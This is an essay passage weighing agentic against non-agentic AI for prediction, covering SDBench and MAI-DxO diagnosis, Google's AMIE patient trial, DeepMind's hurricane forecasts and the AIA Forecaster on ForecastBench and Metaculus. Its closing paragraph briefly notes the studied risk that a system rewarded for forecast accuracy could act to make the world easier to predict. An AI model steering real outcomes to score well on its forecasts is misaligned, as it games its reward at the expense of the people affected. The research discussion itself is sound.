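Looking up similar cases can make a model's predictions worse. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. Given only the discharge summary, the model had an average AUROC of 0.858 across 11 types of cancer. Adding the summaries and outcomes of five similar patients lowered this to 0.818, and adding five random patients lowered it by about as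 much. A better method of finding similar patients recovered roughly half the loss. A larger model also did best with the summary alone.

The examples did raise the share of correct yes-or-no predictions from 75.1% to 82.8%, but only because the model predicted death less often. Predicting survival for every patient would have been correct 83.6% of the time. With no examples in the prompt, adjusting the threshold for predicting death raised the model's accuracy to 86.5%.

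Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal state contained more information about patients' outcomes than its answer did. A simple classifier trained on that internal state, using the outcomes of 8,126 patients, scored 0.868. That is only 0.01 better than the model's immediate answer, which suggests that longer deliberation had little easily accessible information left to use. On the same summaries, the model did about as well as conventional text classifiers trained on past patients, so its answer was not a weak starting point.

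An agent could still save labour after the estimate by booking the follow-up appointment or drafting the letter to the patient. It might also judge rare and complicated cases better, where no hospital has enough past patients to train a classifier and the diagnosis takes several steps of reasoning. But the gains on exam questions came from a model reasoning in a single answer or from pooling several answers, and an oracle can do both. Agents have more to offer when the record is incomplete and something has to decide what to ask the patient next.

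## Diagnosis when the evidence must be gathered

Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His team built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which makes doctors and AI systems gather the evidence themselves and puts a price on every test. If choosing evidence well requires an agent, agents should outperform non-agentic AI on this benchmark.

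### How SDBench works

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Each exercise opens with two or three sentences about the patient. In one, the doctor or AI learns at first only that a 52-year-old man in Argentina had a fever, respiratory failure, cloudy patches on his lung scans and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

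A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. In early trials it replied "Not Available" when someone requested a test that the published article didn't mention, which hinted that the original doctors had taken a different diagnostic approach. The Gatekeeper now makes up a plausible result instead. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

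Another model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 using rules that doctors wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The Judge's scoring matched that of doctors on 107 of 112 diagnoses, and in four of the five disagreements the doctors thought the scoring was too strict. A visit costs $300, including any questions and physical examination, and test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system.

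### One model in five roles

Microsoft's own entrant, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a scaffold in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
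- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would do as well, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks up to five questions, orders tests, or gives a diagnosis if it is certain enough. In some versions a separate call to the model estimates the cost of the tests, and the panel can then cancel them.

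In one case, a 63-year-old woman had trouble breathing, swollen legs and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, MAI-DxO's leading diagnosis was an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease, so it ordered an inexpensive blood test for the IgG4 antibody. The result was normal, so MAI-DxO moved a rarer condition, Erdheim-Chester disease, to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the legs.

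The Gatekeeper made up that antibody result while it had access to the correct diagnosis. Invented results may therefore fit the true disease more closely than a real patient's would, which could make SDBench easier than it looks.

### The scores

The 2025 version of the study compared MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, with language models given only a short prompt and with 21 doctors from the United States and Britain. The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 newest cases and couldn't use search engines, language models or other references.

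| Entrant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

*Science* published a newer version on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly. Doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, so the ban on references explains only a small part of the gap between them and MAI-DxO. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

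These large leads over doctors don't measure the capability gap between agents and predictors. Plain o3 also chose its own questions and tests in a loop, so comparing it with MAI-DxO compares two agents. MAI-DxO's scaffold raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, which could be chance, though it cut the cost of testing by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the scaffold.

Even the saving may be due less to the panel than it seems. The short prompt for o3 told it to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but didn't mention money, while MAI-DxO had a role devoted to limiting expense. Nori and colleagues didn't report results for o3 with a sentence added to its prompt asking it to avoid unnecessary expense.

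### What the gathering was worth

Two variants of MAI-DxO could show how much the evidence contributed with the model held constant. Instant Answer gives a diagnosis from the opening summary alone, and Question Only can question the patient but can't order tests. Nori and colleagues plotted both variants' scores on a chart but didn't state the numbers. They reported that the best plain models for their cost ranged from 30–50% correct with minimal testing to 70–79% with extensive testing. The stronger models also ordered more tests, so that range reflects both model strength and testing.

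Extra tests soon stopped helping MAI-DxO much. Removing the budget raised the average cost per case by $2,339 and accuracy by two percentage points, which is about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. So a system with good judgement needed only a moderate amount of well-chosen evidence.

Nori and colleagues also tested how much reacting to each result helps. On the 56 newest cases, MAI-DxO got 83.9% right whether it made requests one at a time or in batches. Making them one at a time cost $3,991 a case, while batches took fewer rounds but cost $5,084. The engineer searching for the alloy's cut-off faced the same trade-off. For a patient, fewer rounds can also mean fewer needles and less waiting, so a clinic might prefer batches despite the higher cost.

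Another way to measure the value of gathering evidence is to give a model the whole case at once. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did this with OpenAI's o1-preview, an older model than o3, in a study *Science* published in April 2026. According to M3 Global Research, a medical market-research company, the model's answers included the right diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time across the study's reasoning tasks. MAI-DxO's score is similar, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the value of gathering evidence, because the cases and grading were different. Including the right diagnosis among several is also easier than giving the single final diagnosis that SDBench requires.

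The same study tested the model on the records of 76 real emergency patients. The researchers graded its diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports scores of 67% for the model and 55% for physicians. Hospital staff had chosen the evidence, so the model worked as an oracle giving a second opinion.

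### The patient who drank hand sanitiser

Nori and colleagues use one case to show how MAI-DxO saves money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitiser. Without MAI-DxO, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431.

In MAI-DxO's first round, Dr. Hypothesis noted that the timing suggested an exposure in the hospital. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, and he admitted it. A blood test for toxic alcohols then supported the diagnosis. The work-up cost $795 in total.

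Nori and colleagues picked this example themselves, but it shows clearly that the difficult step was thinking of hand sanitiser. Once someone has thought of it, almost any rule for choosing questions would lead to asking about it, since the question is nearly free and the answer could settle the case. The chemists who never considered moisture in the gas had the same problem of a missing theory.

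An oracle could probably have supplied that explanation. A doctor could ask a language model to list what might make a patient ill several days into a hospital stay. MAI-DxO's advantage here was a standing instruction to keep considering several explanations and look for evidence against the most likely one, which any scaffold can include in its prompts.

### Rules that choose tests

Doctors and computer scientists were writing programs for this kind of diagnosis long before language models. Gorry and Barnett published their experience with one in 1968, and Heckerman and colleagues described Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists, in 1992. According to Nori and colleagues, such systems reached expert level in several fields by combining Bayesian probability with decision theory. The programs updated the probability of each disease after every finding and chose tests by explicit calculation.

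That calculation can use expected information gain, but a hospital also cares about which mistakes it makes. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a serious infection, and the hospital counts a missed infection as a loss of $10,000 and an unnecessary treatment as a loss of $1,000. Without a test, the expected loss is 0.8 × $1,000 = $800 if the doctor treats the patient and 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 if the doctor doesn't, so the doctor should treat.

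Suppose a test is right 90% of the time for infected and uninfected patients alike, and the doctor treats only patients who test positive. The chance of an unnecessary treatment is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, and the chance of a missed infection is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. The expected loss falls to $80 + $200 = $280, so the test is worth $800 − $280 = $520. The program orders the test if it costs less than that, and stops testing when no test is worth its price.

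Unlike the halving rule, this one depends on what the hospital wants, but only through two dollar amounts that anyone can read and change.

The early systems never spread widely, mainly because experts had to supply the probabilities by hand. A program covering 500 diseases and 1,000 findings needs half a million probabilities, even if it assumes the findings are independent once the disease is known. Later programs avoided some of this work. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, mention Babylon Health's symptom checker, a Bayesian system that questioned patients directly and whose accuracy varied. They also cite a newer system that combines several trained classifiers with hand-written rules. In a retrospective evaluation, it produced diagnoses and treatment plans that might be useful for online urgent care.

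A language model can now estimate probabilities that once took experts years to collect. If the estimates are good enough, this removes the main obstacle that Nori and colleagues identify.

### When one step ahead is too few

The rule in the infection example scores one test at a time, and sometimes it fails completely. Suppose a disease is present exactly when one of two blood markers is positive and the other is negative. Each marker is positive in half of all patients, independently of the other, so half the patients have the disease and a doctor starts with 1 bit of uncertainty.

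Whether the first marker is positive or negative, the patient has the disease only if the second marker is the opposite, which has a 50% chance. The doctor therefore learns nothing about the disease from the first test alone, so its expected information gain is 0 bits. The same is true of the second test on its own. Together, the two tests settle the diagnosis and provide the full 1 bit. A program that looks only one step ahead would order neither test and leave the patient undiagnosed.

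Perfect cases like this must be rare. If the second marker is positive in 60% of patients instead of half, testing the first gives 0.03 bits of information, and testing the second afterwards gives 0.97. A program that always orders the most informative remaining test would then find the answer if no other test offered more than the first marker's 0.03 bits. One that skips tests offering less than, say, 0.05 bits would still miss it. Milder versions are common in medicine. The time of day a nurse draws blood doesn't indicate whether a patient is healthy, but a doctor needs it to interpret the level of cortisol, a hormone that normally peaks in the morning.

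The remedy is to score combinations of tests. With 100 possible tests there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, which a computer can score quickly if it has the probabilities. But there are about 17 trillion sets of ten, and a complete plan also has to specify what to do after each possible result. A program can't check every plan of that length, so it has to concentrate on the promising ones.

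Planning a sequence of tests is the part of diagnosis where an agent has the best chance of outperforming a simple rule. A model that has learned from many simulated patients could recognise a good sequence without checking the alternatives, much as AlphaGo recognises a good move. But MAI-DxO did well on very hard cases for about $2,400, so hospitals rarely need to plan ten steps ahead, and a program that looks two or three tests ahead may be enough.

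MAI-DxO can order three tests at once, so it could request both markers together if the language model had learned that they are informative as a pair. Nori and colleagues didn't measure whether its panel ever chose tests this way.

### Replacing the panel

MAI-DxO was tested as an agent, running on a reward-trained model that chose its own questions and decided when to stop. But a doctor could carry out its proposals, which would make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The doctors in SDBench made about 14 requests per case. If relaying each took a minute, this would add about 14 minutes to a difficult diagnosis, and someone has to speak to the patient and draw the blood anyway. Branwen's point about slow humans therefore matters little here, except in places with no doctor.

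It is less clear whether choosing the tests requires a model that pursues a goal. Two of the five roles resemble parts of the older Bayesian programs: Dr. Hypothesis estimates probabilities, and Dr. Test-Chooser looks for the tests that best separate the candidate diseases. In MAI-DxO the language model does both in words. A stricter design would ask the model only for the likely diseases and the chance of each test result under each disease, and ordinary code would then choose the tests, as in the infection example.

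This comparison would be cheap, because Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents per case, or about $46 for one pass through all 304 cases. They could also give each finished transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask for a diagnosis, which would separate skill at choosing evidence from skill at judging it.

The code version could easily do worse than a panel that argues in words. A language model's probabilities may be poor, as SciPredict found when models predicted experiments, and a formula would use them without correction. A panel can detect that a result makes no sense and ask a new kind of question. MAI-DxO's scores show that a structured loop works very well, but not whether this is due to the structure or to the model's freedom within it.

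### From simulated cases to a clinic

SDBench includes no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints, so a system that always favored rare diagnoses might do well on it but needlessly alarm many patients in ordinary practice. The emergency cases in the *Science* version are more typical, but they are still simulations. The prices don't account for discomfort, risk or delay. All the doctors were generalists, who in practice would send many of these patients to a specialist. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft didn't compare MAI-DxO with teams of specialists. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel but has given no start date.

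Google has tested a diagnostic chatbot, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), on real patients at the same hospital. Between April and November 2025, it chatted by text with 100 adults up to five days before their urgent-care appointments. Brodeur and colleagues built AMIE from Google's Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. Its scaffold takes each conversation through five phases: introductions, medical history, checking the possible diagnoses, presenting them, and final questions. Within each phase, the model picks questions based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing, but it can't order tests.

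A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice might cause harm, or if the patient asked. No doctor had to stop a conversation. Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervising doctor added or corrected something three times, once because AMIE said a past operation was still to come. *The Lancet* published the study in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that in the published version supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

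Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 to analyze. Eight weeks later, doctors used the medical records to establish each patient's final diagnosis. That diagnosis was AMIE's first choice in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and somewhere on its list of up to seven in 90%. Reviewers who didn't know whose work they were judging rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

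These results are encouraging for a system that could only talk, since the clinicians could also examine the patient. But the clinicians usually had AMIE's notes, so their diagnoses weren't independent of AMIE's. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on the judgement of clinicians who may have read AMIE's list first. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases that a test did confirm. The patients were also younger than the clinic's usual ones, and all had a computer and spoke English. Google has since enabled AMIE to consult by video, but *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) describes this only in simulated settings.

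The study had no comparison group, such as patients given a fixed questionnaire, so it can't show whether AMIE's freedom to choose its questions helped. Brodeur and colleagues note that a questionnaire from 1949, the Cornell Medical Index, picked up relevant facts that doctors' own questions had missed. But two people had to leave the study because the chat revealed that they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their records, a pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. A questionnaire about the recorded complaint might not have revealed that.

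Brodeur and colleagues also looked at AMIE's working list of diagnoses after each exchange. The lists were often accurate early in the conversation, which suggests that many later questions added little. AMIE's confidence also rose at a similar rate whether its final list was right or wrong. If a clinic set such a system to stop asking questions at 90% confidence, it would therefore stop about as readily when the diagnosis was wrong as when it was right. A fixed rule that used the same probabilities would have the same problem.

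## Forecasting the weather and world events

Weather forecasters rarely have to go looking for evidence, because satellites, balloons and buoys collect data around the clock, whatever anyone wants to predict. Someone estimating the chance of a ceasefire or a bank failure does have to look for it, much as a doctor has to order a test to learn a patient's antibody level. If agents' advantage comes from choosing evidence, they should add little to weather forecasts and much more to forecasts of political and economic events.

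### From one atmosphere to fifty futures

Conventional weather models solve the equations that govern the movement of air, which takes a supercomputer. AI weather models don't use these equations. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), told Michigan Public (2025) that the models find, in historical records, patterns too subtle for a person to extract.

GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, learned from about 40 years of such records. Its input is the temperature, wind, humidity and other atmospheric conditions at points all over the globe, both now and 12 hours ago. To predict the weather 12 hours ahead, the program starts with random noise. A neural network removes the noise in stages until it has a weather map that could plausibly follow the two input states. That map becomes part of the input for the next step, and 30 steps cover 15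 days.

Small errors in the starting measurements grow over time, so a single predicted future would look more certain than it should. GenCast therefore repeats the process with fresh noise, perhaps 50 times, to produce a set of futures called an ensemble. If a hurricane passes within 50 miles of a town in 15 of the 50 futures, the forecast probability is 30%.

GenCast is non-agentic on both conditions. It runs in a loop but doesn't choose any actions, and its developers trained it to recover real weather maps from noisy versions, without rewarding it for any effect on the world.

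### Hurricane tracks in 2025

DeepMind released a separate hurricane model in June 2025. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), DeepMind trained it on global weather history and 45 years of cyclone records. The model produces an ensemble of predicted tracks, and the NHC compares their average with each storm's actual path.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other models and with the NHC's official forecasts for the 2025 season. The table gives the average distance between a storm's predicted and actual centres, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Within each column, every method predicted the same storms at the same times.

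| Method | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| NHC official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| HCCA, a corrected blend of models | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| European physics-based model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| American physics-based model (GFS) | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
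| Simple baseline | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
| Number of forecasts | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

DeepMind's average error in three-day forecasts of Atlantic storms was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, 35% smaller than the European model's and about half the American model's. Cangialosi and colleagues call its lead over the official forecast slight, probably because they measure skill as the improvement on a simple baseline that uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. By that measure, DeepMind's skill was 77% and the official forecast's was 72%.

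DeepMind's five-day forecasts for the Atlantic were slightly worse than the official ones. But there were only 59 such forecasts, and many were for the same storm because the National Hurricane Center issues one every six hours.

The forecasters who issue the official forecasts could consult DeepMind's model along with all the others. According to the National Weather Service, the NHC first tested the new AI models with its partners, then began using them as guidance during the 2025 season. Even with access to DeepMind's model, the best predictor, the forecasters did worse than the model alone on most track forecasts, much as doctors with access to GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. The forecasters had only a few months to learn how far to trust the model.

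The official forecasts did better on wind speed. DeepMind's model roughly matched them in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific its average error four days ahead was 15.9 knots, compared with 14.5 for the official forecasts and 13.1 for the best regional hurricane model. The regional model is also a non-agentic predictor, so this result is not evidence that agents forecast better.

### The 2026 season

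DeepMind's lead in forecasting hurricane tracks seems to have grown in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's preliminary figures for the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September, in which DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% five days ahead.

In October, Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida panhandle. Meszaros (2026) reported for NPR, in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that conventional models initially forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western panhandle from the start. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, adds that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall a day or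 more too late, an error that could leave people on the road when the storm arrives.

Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so there is little Atlantic evidence for that year. The NHC published its official figures for 2025 in March 2026, so the official comparison for 2026 is probably some months away.

DeepMind's forecasts also change more from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the smallest average track error, but Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner and more steadily. Local 10 notes that the NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. A short program could make DeepMind's forecasts somewhat steadier by averaging the last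 few runs, but they would then be slower to reflect a real change in the storm's course, as human forecasts sometimes are.

A simple correction may also fix a more serious fault in another AI model. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but underestimated wind speeds so badly that historical averages would have been more accurate. In August 2026 the centre added a correction to the model's output. In tests on the 2025 season, the correction cut the error by two-thirds.

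Even in weather forecasting, people choose a small part of the evidence. Forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks are more accurate while US coastal warnings are in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to extra measurements, such as those from aircraft that fly into the storm. People decide when to send the aircraft, and a fixed rule could help them by calculating where a measurement would best distinguish between the ensemble's possible futures. This is another use of expected information gain.

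### Scoring a probability

Forecasters of world events such as ceasefires read the news, look up how often similar events have happened, and settle on a probability. They have no equivalent of the satellite data used to forecast the weather.

The usual way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts rates and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

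Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of a cut is 70%, answering 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Exaggerating to 90% scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as answering 50%. Even a perfect forecaster can't average better than 0.21 on questions this uncertain, so scores are comparable only on the same questions.

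ForecastBench, a test that Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects such questions from prediction markets and from data series that track world events. One is whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025, and others concern chess players' ratings. The original set has 498 questions with answers from the general public and from superforecasters, people who have consistently beaten the average of a crowd. The superforecasters' median answers scored 0.111, and the public's scored 0.145. A forecaster who always gave a two-thirds probability to the actual outcome would also score 0.111.

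### Ten searchers and a supervisor

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, that matched the superforecasters on this test. It runs on OpenAI's o3 and works in three stages.

First, ten copies of the model research the question separately. Each chooses what to search for, reads the results, and can search again before returning a probability with its reasoning. Their probabilities often differ because one copy misses an important article or starts from the wrong historical frequency.

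A supervisor, which is another call to the model, then reads all ten arguments and looks for where they differ. It runs its own searches to settle those points and proposes a new probability. The system uses this figure only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change. Otherwise it averages the ten original probabilities.

Finally, a formula makes the probability more extreme. Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right, and they suspect training on human ratings is the cause. The formula, a form of Platt scaling, converts the probability *p* into its log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), multiplies by √3, and converts back. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.035; if it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.66. So the formula helps only if the original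 forecasts are usually on the right side of 50%. The multiplier came from earlier theoretical work rather than being fitted to these questions, which makes it less likely that the improvement is a fluke of the test.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench, original set | ForecastBench, updated set | Busy prediction markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1099 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | 0.1152 | Not tested |
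| o3 | 0.1221 | 0.1262 | 0.1324 |
| General public | 0.1451 | 0.1510 | Not tested |
| Market price | Not available | Not available | 0.1106 |

The system's small lead over the superforecasters could easily be chance. On the 1,610 harder questions in the last column, which covers politics, economics and technology, the market price was more accurate than the system. Combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, gave 0.106, slightly better than the price alone. So the system's forecasts contained information that the traders had missed or undervalued.

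### What each step adds

Alur and colleagues also tested the same model with three levels of freedom to search. The first version couldn't search. The second wrote three queries in advance, and the program gave it the results. The third searched freely, choosing each query based on earlier results. The table shows what these and the other steps contributed on the original ForecastBench set.

| Change | Before | After | Improvement |
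|---|---|---|---|
| Three queries written in advance, instead of no search | 0.1230 | 0.1174 | 0.0056 |
| Self-directed search, instead of three queries | 0.1174 | 0.1140 | 0.0034 |
| Average of ten forecasts, instead of one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Supervisor that searches, instead of a plain average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
| Correction formula, applied to the plain average | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |

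These are separate comparisons, so the improvements can't be added together. A single line of arithmetic helped more than self-directed search did. The three fixed queries provided about 62% of the benefit of searching, and letting the model direct its own searches added the other 38%. That 38% equals about a tenth of the difference between the public and the superforecasters.

The choice of search engine mattered more than self-direction. With a second, weaker engine, the model scored 0.1217 with three queries written in advance and 0.1182 when it directed its own search. Self-direction again improved the score by about 0.0034, while switching to the better engine improved it by about 0.0043, whichever way the model searched. The similar gain with both engines makes the benefit of self-direction more believable. But the comparison didn't hold the number of queries equal, and a self-directed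 model can search more often, so ten queries written in advance might have closed some of the gap.

The supervisor's results are better evidence for letting a model look things up. When it could only read the ten forecasts and reason about them, it scored 0.1168, worse than their average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. It beat the average only when it could check disputed facts.

Search made a far larger difference on live questions. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on markets that were still open, 64 of which closed within days. It scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market price scored 0.111. Answering 50% every time would have scored better than the system did without search. The model's training data ended more than a year before these questions, but less than a year before the original ForecastBench set. A market about to close also often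 depends on that week's news. The test shows that fresh evidence is essential, but it didn't include the version with three queries, so it doesn't show that the model has to choose that evidence itself.

Earlier studies had found that search didn't help language models to forecast. Alur and colleagues attribute this to crude search methods and the practice of including the market price in the prompt. On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, telling the model the price improved its score from 0.116 to 0.103 without any search, about 42% of the improvement that self-directed search achieved. The price already reflects what thousands of traders have found out. A predictor that does well with it relies on their research, just as one that reads a finished case file relies on the doctor who ordered the tests.

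Later evidence from live tournaments is mixed. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between bots. In its autumn 2025 contest, the five best systems with elaborate scaffolds beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points a question, about the gain from nine months of progress in the underlying models. The simple bots got current news and pooled five forecasts. But the five systems were the winners of a large field, and their scaffolds differed from the simple bots in much more than search. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 contest, in which eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups. Chance could explain the small differences in their scores. DeepSeek-R1 was more than a year old by then, and a stronger model might make better use of a good search tool.

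### Answers that leak from the future

Researchers often test forecasters on past questions because the answers are already known. The forecaster must work only from what people knew at the time, which is hard to ensure.

Alur and colleagues set a search engine to exclude anything published after 21 July 2024, then searched for information about the shares of the fashion company Tapestry. The engine returned the price in July 2025, taken from a live display on an old page. A search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi, with the same cut-off, returned his rating from that December because the engine used the current version of his Wikipedia page.

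They estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained a leak of this kind. Self-directed search may involve more queries, so leaks could affect it more. If leaks occurred independently at that rate, a forecast based on three results would have a 5% chance of including at least one, and a forecast based on twenty would have a 28% chance. Part of the apparent benefit of letting a model direct its own searches could therefore come from finding leaked answers.

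To check, Alur and colleagues had another language model flag suspicious results. Removing everything it flagged raised the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Assuming a 50% forecast on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. In that worst case, the increase is about a fifth of the advantage of self-directed search, so leaks probably don't explain most of that advantage. However, the flagging model missed 9 of 25 real leaks in a sample that people reviewed by hand.

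With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in place of o3, the system scored 0.1076 on the busy prediction markets and appeared to beat the market price. But 17% of its searches had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions, so Alur and colleagues rejected the result.

### Bots against professionals

Open questions avoid the problem, because nobody has written the answer down yet. Metaculus uses them to compare a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters, called Pros. Its scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is like giving the actual outcome 61% when the other team gave it 50%.

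Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the Pros' lead fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last result is a statistical tie. The best individual people still have an edge. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

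Other results from 2026 are consistent with this. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, judged that AI agents were probably as good as skilled human forecasters. On 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

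*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, so the tournaments are much better evidence.

These contests compare bots with people, so none of them measures the capability gap between non-agentic AI and agents. A bot given a fixed set of articles competes alongside one that searches freely, but the two usually also differ in model, budget and prompts.

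### Whether searching needs a goal

The AIA Forecaster fails both conditions for being non-agentic. OpenAI trained o3 with rewards, and each copy runs in a loop where it chooses its own searches. In most other respects, the forecaster is very different from the agents that worry Bengio's group. Searching lets it read about the world but hardly change anything, and a search, like the halving rule, doesn't favour any outcome.

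A forecaster can calculate the value of a search as the expected reduction in Brier score. The forecaster who gives a rate cut a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21. Suppose a speech by the bank's governor has a two-in-three chance of raising that probability to 95% and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 20%. The expected score after reading the speech is ⅔ × 0.0475 + ⅓ × 0.16 = 0.085, a reduction of 0.125. An article that would only move the forecast to 75% or 65% would reduce the expected score by 0.0025. A fixed scaffold could ask a model to suggest searches and estimate how far each might move the forecast, then run the most valuable one and repeat.

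Such a scaffold would still depend on the model to think of the speech. It would also need good estimates of what each search might reveal, and models have been poor at the similar task of predicting the results of laboratory experiments. A model that follows up a surprising article doesn't need those estimates.

A person could also run the searches. If each of the ten copies made 15 searches and each search took a minute to relay, one forecast would take two and a half hours. A finance ministry could easily spend that long on a question about a possible default. The 1,610 market questions would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, so an automatic loop makes sense there even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

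Genewein and colleagues described an incentive for a system to make the world easier to predict. This incentive becomes more worrying if developers reward the system for accuracy on future events and also let it trade, send messages or publish. Forecasts can change outcomes even without such a reward. For example, hospital risk scores can change what happens to patients when doctors act on them.

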